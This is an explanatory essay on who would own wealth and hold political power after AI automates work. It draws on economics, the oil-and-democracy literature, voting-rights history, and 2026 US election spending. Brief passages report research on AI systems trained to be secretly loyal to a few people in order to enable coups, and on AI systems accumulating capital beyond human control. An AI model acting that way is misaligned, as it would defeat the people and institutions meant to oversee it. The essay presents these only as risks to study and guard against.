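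The difference depends on how well machines can substitute for workers. Suppose a town has 100 hammers that rent for $10 each, so their owners receive $1,000. If the owners buy another 100 hammers and there are too few workers to use them all, the rent might fall to $4, leaving the owners with only $800. The workers earn more because labour is now the scarce input. Economists call labour and capital gross complements in this case, and this relationship has historically kept wealth accumulation from becoming self-reinforcing. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy.

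If the extra hammers came with robots to swing them, the rent might fall only to $9, and the owners would receive $1,800. Capital and labour are then gross substitutes, so owners who save more receive a larger share of total income. In Trammell's full-automation scenario, that share eventually approaches 100 per cent.

The distribution of income would then follow the distribution of wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for company shares. Because shares would gain far more value from automation than ordinary houses would, he thinks the coefficient for income could reach around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

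It could keep rising, because rich investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms held 19 per cent of American corporate capital when Trammell wrote, up from 8 per cent in 2000. He gave xAI as an example of a company that ordinary pension savers could not invest in. They now can through SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed that November. But both companies were already worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more when they listed, and earlier investors had made most of the gains.

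Small differences in saving and returns compound. If two investors start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 18 per cent a year and the other's by 12 per cent, the first will have 20 times as much as the second after 50 years.

New companies have often interrupted this process. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he started the rocket company Blue Origin, but SpaceX began two years later with much less money and overtook it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* uses this example to show that money has been a poor substitute for exceptional people. If rich investors could buy AI that was as good as any founder, talented newcomers would lose their main advantage.

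Trammell concludes that a progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, and that countries would have to coordinate it. Otherwise, investors could build their new robot factories in whichever country taxed them least. He accepts that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth would depend directly on saving.

### What critics of the argument say

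Some economists questioned whether the tax has to fall on wealth. Tom Holden pointed out that governments could equalise what people are able to spend by taxing consumption instead. In notes added in January 2026, Trammell agrees that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, would not discourage saving in the simplest version of his model. But ownership would still end up in very few hands. The choice between the taxes therefore depends on whether concentrated ownership is harmful in itself, for example because it gives the owners political power.

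Piketty places less weight on economic laws than Trammell's use of his theory might suggest. According to The Spokesman-Review, he blamed policy for the current concentration of American wealth, saying "there's nothing natural about this". He added that politics can change direction quickly.

A more radical objection is that today's rich would lose out as well. A commenter on the essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that capital would probably end up belonging to AI systems. Rapid change would create new kinds of capital, and AI systems would identify the valuable ones before any human investor or index fund did. In the formula, r for human investors would fall well below g.

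*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital and the AI systems respect human property. The human economy keeps growing slowly, but its share of the total gradually shrinks toward zero. Inequality among people may fall, because they would all be in the slower-growing economy. In a closed automated economy with human owners, some people would own the faster-growing part, but everyone else's share of the total would shrink in the same way.

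Trammell's forecast is mainly about relative shares. Under his definition of full automation, people could still work and even earn very high wages, as long as machines can make close substitutes for everything people value. He is therefore not predicting that most people will be poor, and extreme inequality would not by itself show that a small share was too little to live on.

### Buying shares while wages last

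People who still earn wages could use them to buy a larger share. AI companies have reason to sell them stock while the companies still need outside money, and Anthropic still needed a great deal of it in 2026.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) study when this need would end. They call the turning point "automation breakaway". It comes when the savings of the owners of machines and AI can pay for further automation without workers' savings.

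Suppose an economy produces 100 and must invest 30 to keep automating. Owners receive 50 and save 40 per cent of it, which provides 20. Workers receive the other 50 and save 20 per cent, which provides the remaining 10. If automation then raises the owners' income to 75, their savings alone provide 30, and automation can continue without the workers' savings. This would be true even if total output had fallen to 95, as long as the owners still received 75 and the investment needed stayed the same. In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation can likewise become easier to finance while making the economy less productive, because it moves income to the people who finance it.

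They also find that a forward-looking investor would start relying less on workers' savings while those savings were still useful, because it would expect wages to shrink. Companies might therefore stop raising money from the public well before most people lost their jobs. Anthropic, for example, probably won't sell more shares soon.

Outsiders could still buy existing shares on the stock market if the companies remained listed. Trammell doubts that many companies in a very unequal world would bear the cost of listing "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

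### Would food and land stay affordable?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if GDP became astronomically large, even tiny fractions of it would be fortunes to those who received them, as Pueyo recounts in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, one-thousandth of all income would equal the world's entire income today. The economist Robin Hanson also expected enormous profits for owners of capital.

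That comparison leaves out the prices of food and land, which could rise along with the owners' wealth. How much people can buy of something in fixed supply depends on their share of total wealth, not the absolute amount they have. In the earlier example, outsiders became 16 times richer in 17 years while the economy grew 32-fold. They could buy far more factory-made goods, but if the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, they could afford only half as much land as before.

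We can estimate how small a share would be too small. Suppose outsiders need a tenth of the world's land and other natural resources, measured by value, to feed and house themselves. Renting that tenth would cost them a tenth of all income from natural resources.

| Natural resources' share of all income | Share of all income outsiders would need for rent |
| --- | --- |
| 5% (about the level today) | 0.5% |
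| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% |

At today's level Bostrom's claim holds, because even a 1 per cent share would cover the rent twice over. But the share that outsiders need could rise as their actual share falls. If their share starts at 10 per cent of all income and halves every 17 years, it will fall to 2 per cent after about 40 years. By then the economy would have grown about 3,000-fold, and natural resources could easily be scarce enough to earn 20 per cent of income.

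The share of income that goes to natural resources has not been rising, and Trammell thinks it may stay low for a long time. But he expects it to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Barnett also expects land and energy to be the main constraints in the long run.

Whether a small share would be enough depends largely on what the owners want. They can eat only so much, however rich they become. Trammell thinks quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would take no interest in family houses around Kansas City. Pueyo, however, assumes that firms generally try to grow as fast as their environment allows. Such a firm would always have a use for more farmland and would outbid the farmers who work it.

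Investors don't seem to expect land prices to rise sharply soon. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Families worried about land prices could protect themselves by buying land, but tenants with no savings could not.

### Gifts, pledges and rights

If outsiders owned too little to live on, the owners could make up the difference. The share of output this took would depend heavily on how much the economy had grown by then. Suppose outsiders now earn 60 per cent of all income, and the owners replace all of it after wages disappear. This would take 30 per cent of output in an economy twice as large as today's, 6 per cent in one ten times as large, and 0.06 per cent in one a thousand times as large.

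A gift of that last size, 0.06 per cent of income, would hardly hurt an owner who had rivals. If the owner's wealth grew by 20 per cent a year, after a century it would be about 1 per cent less than that of a rival who gave nothing. Competition is therefore a weak reason to expect owners to give nothing once the economy is very large. It is a much better reason to worry about the economy's first few doublings, when replacing people's wages would take up a substantial part of the owners' growth.

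Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The pledged shares make up only about 8 per cent of the company and are worth at least $112 billion, which is a huge sum for charity. Divided among the world's 8 billion people, it would be a single payment of about $14 each.

The founders could give the shares to foundations, which American law generally requires to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Five per cent of $112 billion is $5.6 billion, or 70 cents a year for each person in the world. If the shares returned 20 per cent, a foundation that spent the minimum would grow by 15 per cent a year. Trammell expects foundations that spend slowly to receive an increasing part of all income. Everyone else would then depend on the foundations' trustees as well as on the other owners.

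Someone who lives on gifts, even generous ones, is in a weaker position than a shareholder. Shareholders can vote, borrow against their shares, and go to court if the company withholds a dividend it owes them. The recipient of a gift can do none of this, and has to hope that the donor's heirs will keep giving. The donor also decides who qualifies, and can attach conditions or leave out anyone who causes trouble.

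Giving people the shares themselves would solve part of this problem, as long as courts kept enforcing their ownership. But a family without wages might have to sell its shares within a few years, probably to someone who already owned a lot of them. Giving each person an equal claim on a public fund, and making that claim impossible to sell, would prevent this.

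## Does being economically needed give people political power?

An equal claim on a public fund has value only while the government keeps paying it. Governments already pay pensions to people who no longer work, but they have always needed most of their citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. This may be why they treat people as well as they do. If so, full automation would threaten people's rights as well as their wages. Two works from 2025 make this argument about AI, and much of the evidence for and against it comes from oil states and the history of voting rights.

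### Control and dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People control them directly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't run without people, so they have to keep most people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative whether or not anyone demands it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence benefits people more than direct control does, and think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

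If machines did most of the work, people would lose the ability to strike and, as their savings ran out, the ability to boycott. They could still vote, so they would have to rely on the state.

The state would also need its citizens less. A government funded by income tax benefits when its citizens are productive, but one funded by taxing AI companies depends on the companies' productivity instead. Human soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials and judges can apply a harsh law leniently. If AI systems took over their work, elections could continue on schedule, but governments could ignore the results with less and less risk.

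Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear that power will pass to AI systems nobody controls. Their argument applies equally to human owners of AI, because a government that doesn't need its people can ignore them whoever controls it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters used the state to make up for what they had lost in the economy, they would only move the problem. A government has reason to listen to a worker who pays $10,000 a year in tax, because it wants the money. It has less reason to listen if that worker loses the job and receives $10,000 a year in benefits instead. Redistribution would keep people fed, but it would make them more dependent on the state.

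### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting.
2. AI will do people's work better and more cheaply, so investing in people will stop paying.
3. A few AI developers, their suppliers and the states where they are based will control the income from AI.
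4. States that live on income from a resource tend to neglect their people, since better schools don't produce more oil.
5. States and companies that live on income from AI will therefore stop investing in people, who will be unable to support themselves or to demand anything.

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people's work. Such countries tend to stay poorer or less democratic than others, a pattern called the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people in its ministries and army.

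The weak point is the move from the second step to the fifth. People who bring in no money can still vote, and votes are a separate reason to look after them in the first step. The conclusion follows only if votes lose their influence once voters are no longer useful.

Some people object that customers will always want humans in certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but governments will have no reason to fund the schools. This reply has the same gap. If parents can vote a government out, it has a reason to fund schools, however little the children will earn.

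One of their examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is also poorly chosen. They ask how the country can have $24 trillion of untapped minerals while 73.5 per cent of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals still in the ground bring a government no income, and the country has been through decades of war. Comparing many countries with and without oil is a better test.

### Does oil keep countries from becoming democratic?

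In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that exported more oil, gas and coal relative to GDP were less democratic five years later. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that fuel exports lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as dependent on them as Kuwait was in 1995, when they equalled 46 per cent of its GDP.

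The harm was greatest in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people found a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points over five years if income per person had been $800 a year, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the idea that people have more political power when their government needs them, because farming employs many more people than drilling and brings the government less money directly.

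Ross also tried to find out how oil hinders democracy. When he controlled for the share of government revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. The lack of taxation may therefore explain part of the effect, but apparently not most of it. Even that part is uncertain, because the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he looked two or three years after a change in taxes. Government spending accounted for 7 per cent of the oil effect and military spending for 6 per cent. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but hardly any demands for democracy.

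A more basic problem with comparing countries is that those such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil, and no list of control variables covers them all. A fixed-effects analysis accounts for many of these differences by comparing each country with itself in years when it had more or less oil income. When Ross tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. But almost none of his other variables had a significant effect either, so 27 years may have been too short a period for the method.

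Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, assembled data going back to 1800. Using fixed effects, they found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also plotted resource income against democracy score for each of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher, while 19 tended to be more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

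Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Before 1918, no country produced $100 of oil per person a year, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries contain little information about oil. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments across the developing world nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new terms. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

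The effect on democracy appears soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it. If only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers, the rest became democracies five times as often.

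Andersen and Ross also object to studying the 53 countries without comparing them to others. Suppose the average democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 in oil states and from 40 to 65 everywhere else. Someone who looked only at the oil states would conclude that oil had done no harm, even though the gap between the two groups had grown from 10 points to 25. Something like this happened after the 1970s, when both groups became more democratic but countries without oil moved further and faster.

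The estimated effect is fairly small and depends on when it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person, one standard deviation in the data, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the assumed start is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores.

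Later work has mostly supported Andersen and Ross on the direction of the effect. Lall corrected for missing data and found the same break after nationalisation. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the strength of the link varies widely by region and institutions. But Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier. Guyana, which recently became a major oil producer, hasn't followed the expected pattern so far. Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not fundamentally transformed its politics.

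The most relevant finding for AI comes from several studies, cited by Andersen and Ross, in which oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. This evidence gives more reason to worry about autocratic governments controlling AI income than to expect established democracies to fail.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and is among the world's richest and most democratic countries. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine discuss Norway as an exception and quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on why other countries may find it hard to copy. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 by the time it discovered oil, and it already had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government closely.

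According to Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when governments get as large a share of their revenue from AI companies as Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds brought in only 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue. If AI companies came to provide 30 per cent, the state would have a new source of income, but Norway's example suggests we could infer little from that about how the state would treat its people.

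Oman and Equatorial Guinea are autocracies, and each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Oman's rulers built public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Neither government needed its people's taxes, so reliance on taxes cannot be the reason their results differed.

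The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think the cause was fear of revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. The Omanis who benefited had a kind of political power, but it didn't come from being economically useful.

Drago and Laine give three reasons why rulers' fear of revolt won't help people much once AI can replace them. Rulers who build hospitals out of fear still have no economic reason to build them. They can return to repression when the threat of revolt passes. And AI surveillance and armed drones could end that threat permanently by finding rebels early and defeating any who remain. The third reason is the strongest, but it depends on machines replacing police and soldiers, which is a different achievement from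 replacing factory and office workers.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

Fear of revolt may also explain why many Western countries became democracies. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson start from a problem rulers face in calming an angry population. Rulers can promise to share their wealth, but people have little reason to believe the sharing will continue once the unrest ends.

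Suppose workers can organise a revolution in only one year out of ten, when a harvest fails or a war goes badly. The rulers offer them 50 in that year and nothing in the other nine, an average of 5 a year. If a revolution would gain the workers 20 a year, they should reject the offer. But if the rulers give them the vote, the workers can also raise taxes on the rich in the quiet years. If the vote gains them 25 a year, it is better for them than a revolution, and the rulers may prefer it too because they keep their lives and most of their property.

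If the workers could threaten revolution every year, they could trust an ordinary promise from the rulers, who would never be safe enough to break it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist movement in Europe, got a welfare state before it became a full democracy, while Britain and France had to extend the vote.

Britain's first Reform Act, passed in 1832 after serious riots, fits the theory fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly he wanted to prevent a revolution. But the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most of the people who had rioted still couldn't vote.

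The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer another explanation for the later reforms. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), they argue that many in the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public services such as clean water instead of favours for a few supporters. If they are right, these elites did not have to be forced to extend the vote.

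Neither explanation makes political power depend directly on work. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, unemployed people can win the vote if their threat of revolt is serious enough. Being economically needed still helps, because strikes bring people together and hurt the rulers without anyone having to fight.

Their theory gives less reassurance that people would keep the vote. The vote works as a promise only because it is harder to take back than a gift of money. If rulers no longer feared revolt, they could abolish elections or ignore them at much less risk. People would then have to rely on courts, constitutions and the rulers' own belief in democracy.

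Kulveit and colleagues treat public education as something states provide because they need skilled workers, and they cite a study by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But her *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that states set up mass schooling largely to teach obedience after violent uprisings. A state that wanted order would therefore have a reason to run schools even if it didn't need the graduates, though people might not want to attend them.

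### What happened when states stopped needing mass armies

States have also needed people to fight. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers who needed their subjects' taxes and military service had to give them more of a say in return. For example, in 1918, during the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

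Mass armies affected taxes too. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that mobilised large armies for the First World War raised their top rates of income tax much more than countries that did not. The top American rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. This was partly because people argued that if the state could conscript poor men to fight, it was fair to tax the rich more heavily.

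Most rich democracies later gave up mass armies, which comes close to testing what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The United States ended the draft in 1973. Young Americans kept the vote, and nobody seriously proposed taking it away because the army no longer needed them. But the top rate of income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1973 to 37 per cent today. The end of the draft is unlikely to be the main cause, since tax rates fell for many other reasons, including competition between countries for investment. Still, the American case shows that people can keep the vote while policy moves in favour of the rich.

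The test is incomplete because the American government still needed these people as workers and taxpayers. AI could remove every form of dependence within a few decades, and no country has experienced that.

### Rights that usefulness doesn't explain

Being needed is not enough to give people power, because they have leverage only if they can withhold what others need. Nearly 4 million people lived in slavery in the United States in 1860, and the cotton that most of them helped to produce made up more than half of the country's exports. Slave owners needed them so badly that they organised patrols, passed laws and eventually fought a war to keep them, and they used violence to stop them from withholding their labour.

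Black men gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870. From 1890 onwards, Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to take the vote away from most of them, even though Southern agriculture still depended heavily on their labour. They lost their political power because the federal government had stopped protecting them.

The timing of women's suffrage also doesn't match women's economic importance. British women did vital work in munitions factories during the First World War, and Parliament gave some women the vote in 1918. But it set the minimum age at 30, which excluded much of the munitions workforce for another ten years. French women also did essential war work and did not get the vote until 1944. New Zealand gave women the vote in peacetime, in 1893, while Switzerland did not let them vote in national elections until 1971. Women's work was indispensable in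 all four countries, so it can't explain why Swiss women got the vote almost 80 years after women in New Zealand.

Some groups have won rights with very little economic leverage. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 banned discrimination against people whom employers had mostly refused to hire. Disabled campaigners couldn't have done much damage by withholding their labour, but they protested, lobbied, and persuaded many politicians and voters who were not disabled.

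These cases are strong evidence that governments sometimes give people more than those people could force them to give, but weaker evidence about a fully automated society. Disabled Americans persuaded a majority that still had leverage of its own, and the state had little to lose by agreeing. If hardly anyone had leverage, campaigners would have to persuade the owners of AI or a government that depended on those owners.

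### Where the comparison with oil fails

An oil state depends on selling most of its oil abroad, so foreign governments can put pressure on it, as they did when sanctions sharply reduced Iran's exports. They may not use that leverage on behalf of the people living under the regime, but a closed automated economy would lack even this limited check.

Oil states also need loyal soldiers. Equatorial Guinea has neglected almost every part of its state except the security services, which its president can't survive without. The men in those services have families and can change sides. Automated police and armies would remove this risk for rulers and make AI considerably more dangerous than oil.

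Another difference makes AI look safer than oil, at least in democracies. Oil income today goes mostly to governments, whereas AI income goes to companies such as Anthropic and Google. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil in the decades when private companies kept much of the profit. If the same held for AI, a rentier state would be a danger mainly where a government owned the AI or took nearly all of the income from it.

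But another danger of private ownership is that a government that got most of its revenue from five AI companies might listen to them more than to its voters. The old oil companies were mostly foreign in the countries where they drilled, and governments eventually forced them out. AI companies in the United States are domestic, and they can fund campaigns and hire former officials. Ross's results can't show how likely a government is to favor the companies in this way, because he counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people's incomes and purchases.

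AI income also differs from oil income in how it reaches the rest of the economy. An oil field employs few people and usually leaves other industries largely unchanged or somewhat worse off, and oil states often had very few taxpayers before they found oil. AI developers sell mostly to businesses that still employ people, so governments of rich countries will have a large population to tax until AI replaces most workers.

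### Would people act in time?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why voters might not notice and stop their own loss of influence. Companies that profit from replacing people would use the profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Rules that kept people in important jobs would be expensive, and the more they cost, the harder companies would try to get around them. A country that held back could also fall behind its rivals, so the most powerful countries might end up being those where people had lost the most influence.

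These pressures are real, but voters have accepted large costs before. Rich countries banned child labour, limited working hours and built welfare states while competing with one another. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these reforms helped the countries that adopted them by making workers healthier and better educated, and that protecting people from AI might bring no such advantage.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is doubtful for the early stages, when a wave of unemployment could still cut AI companies' revenue. It could also bring a hostile government to power while that government still had human officials and soldiers to carry out its orders.

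Norway built its institutions before it found oil. Voters in today's democracies are in a similar position with AI, since employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, each year of automation will make it harder for voters to win protections, and those that AI's owners have to pay for will be the hardest to win.

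## Could the state still tax or restrain the owners?

In one respect it looks easy to make AI's owners pay for other people's protection, because their wealth exists only while a state recognises it. A share in Anthropic is a claim that courts enforce, and a patent is worth nothing in a country whose judges ignore it. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because each draws as much power as a city, and they can't be moved, so a government could send the police to seize one.

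Governments have beaten very rich owners before. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and broke up his oil company with claims for unpaid tax. In 2020 China stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Jack Ma's Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Democracies have to respect more limits. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but gave them back when the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them.

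None of these owners could move their businesses abroad, and none had an army. The owners of AI could be harder to tax if they can move their wealth, win over politicians, make the state dependent on their systems or defend themselves by force.

### Moving profits and data centres

Profits are much easier to move than buildings. Suppose an AI company's French subsidiary would make a profit of $100 million a year if it paid nothing for the model it sells. At a 25 per cent tax rate, it would owe France $25 million. But if the model belongs to another subsidiary, in a country with a 10 per cent rate, the French subsidiary can pay that one $90 million a year to use the model. France then collects $2.5 million and the other country $9 million, so the company saves $13.5 million without moving any chips. French tax officials could argue that the fee is too high, but they would struggle to prove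 it if nobody else sells the same model.

Multinational companies already avoid tax by shifting profits to tax havens. *The Missing Profits of Nations*, by the economists Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, estimated that in 2015 they shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries. Governments sometimes recover the unpaid tax, but slowly. The European Commission ordered Apple in 2016 to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes. Apple won in a lower court in 2020, and the EU's highest court upheld the order only in 2024.

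The United States is better placed than France to tax the owners, because the five leading developers are American and the country taxes its citizens wherever they live. A rich founder who gives up citizenship generally owes tax as if he had sold all his shares the day before. Other governments can tax what local customers spend on AI, but most have no similar claim on the owners.

Companies could limit how much tax a state collects from data centres, even though the buildings can't move, because they choose where to build new ones and replace their chips every few years. If a government took all the profit from a data centre and the company stopped replacing the chips, the government would eventually be left with a building, a good grid connection and obsolete equipment. The oil states that nationalised their industries in the 1970s were in a stronger position because their oil reserves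 stayed in the country. A government that seized an AI company would need a supply of new chips and engineers willing to work for it, and the company might have copies of its models abroad.

Even so, an owner who moves to another country comes under that country's government. The new site needs power, chips that the exporting country allows it to buy, and someone to defend it. Competition between governments for data centres could push taxes down a long way, but at least one state would still have power over the owners.

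### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

Owners who can get the laws they want don't need to leave. In the US elections of November 2026, two networks funded largely by the technology industry together spent more than $110 million. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Owners of AI have funded groups on both sides of the debate over regulating it. The interest group Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to election filings reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. An affiliated non-profit has urged Congress to override state AI laws, Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker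 Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
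| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its main achievement may have been defeating Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Leading the Future also spent $4.1 million on a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, and over $2 million supporting Florida's new governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

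The money did little to change what voters think of AI. The ads it paid for often avoided the subject and discussed issues such as immigration, a tactic the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million, pressure he would not have faced if AI systems had staffed the company.

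Influence is more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. A bill to regulate AI generally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so the industry can block it with the support of 41 senators. A tax would be harder to block, since the Senate can pass one by simple majority under its budget rules.

These sums are also tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic earned about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, more than the two networks combined spent on the whole campaign. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns one of the five leading developers, put more than $445 million of his own money into the elections. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of what the industry could achieve if a government proposed to tax away most of its profits.

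### When the state needs the firms

A government may hesitate to confront a company whose systems it uses every day. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms and resist regulation. Suppose a tax office replaces its inspectors with a model from one of the companies it taxes. The model would then calculate that company's tax bill. The company wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because the office would no longer have staff who could check the calculation.

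Musk and Donald Trump briefly tested this kind of dependence in June 2025. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. NASA had no good replacement for Dragon, but SpaceX also needed the money it received from NASA.

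The government has a stronger position when several companies sell similar AI, because it can drop one and hire another. It would lose that option if one company got far ahead, or if all of them opposed the same tax. 80,000 Hours adds that very fast progress could make elections too infrequent to have much influence. If AI transformed the economy within two years, voters might not be able to react until the companies were already indispensable.

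### Force without soldiers

Tax collection rests on force. If an owner ignores every demand for payment, a court orders officials to seize the property, and the police help if anyone resists. An owner with armed drones might turn the officials away, but would then have to fight the army. A private company would have little chance of winning unless the army relied on AI that the company secretly controlled.

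*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could get that kind of control. A coup has always needed the help of many people, any of whom can refuse or warn someone, but AI could do their work instead. Davidson and colleagues think a country's leader might deploy military AI that openly obeys only that leader, or a developer might train its AI systems, including those that design their successors, to be secretly loyal to a few people. A group could also keep for itself the AI that is best at strategy, hacking and weapons design. The paper's proposed safeguards include AI systems that obey the law above any individual, and audits to look for hidden loyalties.

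An owner who controlled automated force could escape tax without staging a coup, because a finance minister who thought the owner could win a fight with the state would probably not try to collect. But automated force could also strengthen the state. A government with robot police could tax the richest owner without anyone's cooperation, and could put down a protest just as easily.

### Anthropic against the Department of War

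In 2026 the American government tried to make Anthropic, a leading AI developer, change its terms. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These facts, and most of those below, come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

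That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department held that no supplier should have a veto over its operations.

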